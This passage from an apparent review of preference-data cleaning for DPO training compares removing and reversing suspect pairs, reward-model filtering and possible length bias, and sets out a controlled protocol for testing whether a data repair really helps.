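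Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested data cleaning instead of new losses. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 methods and four datasets. For each combination they trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the responses, and these are some of the average scores:

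| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that all six contradict | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
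| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs have one version that removes the pairs and another that reverses them, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removing scored higher than reversing in 16 of them. Reversing beat the uncleaned data in only three.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both responses to such prompts were usually generic or invented, so reversing the label couldn't help. Some of the flagged labels were already correct.

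Removing data by majority vote was the most reliable method. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training loss, including all four with rDPO, so cleaning can improve results even with a robust loss. With four other base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only three of eight cases on the other two datasets.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models contradict halved the average score, while removing the pairs that most of them contradict raised it by a third. Errors are a hard way to explain this, because the larger set includes every pair in the smaller one. Training runs on that dataset may vary a lot.

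The benchmark's other measure, the share of comparisons that the cleaned model won or tied, overstates the benefit of cleaning. Because ties count in the cleaned model's favor, a model compared with an identical one would score above 50%. The model that reversing badly damaged on PKU-SafeRLHF still scored 55%.

### Filtering with one reward model

*When Data is the Algorithm* (November 2025) used a simpler filter, removing every pair in which a single reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. It trained two models on each of five datasets, with and without the filter, and evaluated them on 14 tests. With the filter, the average score was 0.5 to 1.5 points higher in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and most individual test scores improved.

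Improvement in all ten cases is unlikely to be luck. Many of the tests also have objectively right answers, so a reward model's preferences can't directly raise scores on those tests. The gains were uneven, though. For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, more than half of the total gain came from HumanEval and TruthfulQA, and the original UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA's questions.

Correctly ordered preference data can still be poor training data. In the same study, a Llama model trained on a mixture of the five datasets, built using only this filter, averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 when trained on unfiltered TuluDPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 13.8 instead of 22.7. The two datasets differ in more than the filter, so this doesn't show that filtering caused the lower scores.

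### Whether the gains come from removing errors

Better results after a repair don't prove that the repair removed errors. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance at any flip rate, yet its win rate stayed near 54%. RW-DPO was more accurate, with 26 to 51% of its correction applied to flipped pairs, but its win rate was about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, and both ranked unflipped test pairs slightly less accurately.

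Something other than error correction must explain much of that gain. Discounting the pairs a model contradicts may make it move faster in the direction it already favors. Plain DPO was still improving quickly when this experiment stopped after two passes, so moving further would have raised the win rate. Comparing the method with DPO trained for longer, or with a weaker penalty for drift, would test this explanation.

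Two other results also show gains from methods that don't look for wrong labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, IPO trains toward a fixed reward gap, which stops the model from widening gaps forever, but makes no allowance for flipped labels. On TL;DR with no added flips, it beat DPO by 14 points, as much as UDPO did. In PrefCleanBench, keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts, a selection made without using the labels, improved HH-RLHF more than removing the pairs that GPT-4o contradicted.

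A filter can also add its own bias to the data. Suppose the longer response wins in 50 of 100 correctly labelled pairs. A reward model biased toward length contradicts 30 of the 50 labels that favor the shorter response, and the developer drops those 30 pairs. The longer response now wins in 50 of the remaining 70, which teaches a length bonus of log(50/20), or about 0.9. If the judge is also biased toward long answers, the trained model's score goes up even though the developer removed only correct labels.

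Yeh and Li scored the results with a model that was not among the six used for filtering. This is better than reusing one of the six, but reward models are often trained on similar data and may share such preferences. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't say how many errors each method caught or how many good pairs it discarded. Cho and colleagues likewise warn against reading their weights as an audit of the data. People could check for such mistakes directly by reviewing a random sample of the removed or reversed pairs without knowing what the filter did.

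### Testing a repair

To find out whether a repair helps training, a developer can train matched models on the original and repaired data:

1. Use the same starting model, training settings and number of updates for both. If the repair removes pairs, train a further model on data that has lost the same number of pairs at random.
2. Train each version several times with different random seeds.
3. Score the models on a test set that people have checked separately, without using the filter or the model behind it.
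4. Have people compare the outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

Comparing the filtered dataset with the randomly reduced one shows whether the filter chose well or the model just benefited from less data. The equivalent control for a new loss is plain DPO tuned just as carefully, including the number of training passes. In both cases, settings such as the share of pairs to remove should be chosen using separate development data. Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs for some methods and reported the best result, which gave those methods several chances to score well by luck.

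The number of runs matters because the effects are small. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a two-point gain could easily be chance. Ten runs of each version would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

Zhu and Kang's experiment with 600 database questions came close to this design, though it had no version that dropped the faulty examples.

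Reading the outputs can reveal changes that an average score hides. If the repaired model's answers are 50% longer, or it now refuses harmless requests, its higher score may come from the judge's preference for such responses. It also helps to read the results separately for each kind of task and for prompts on which annotators disagreed, since a filter that removed difficult examples or minority views would harm performance there.
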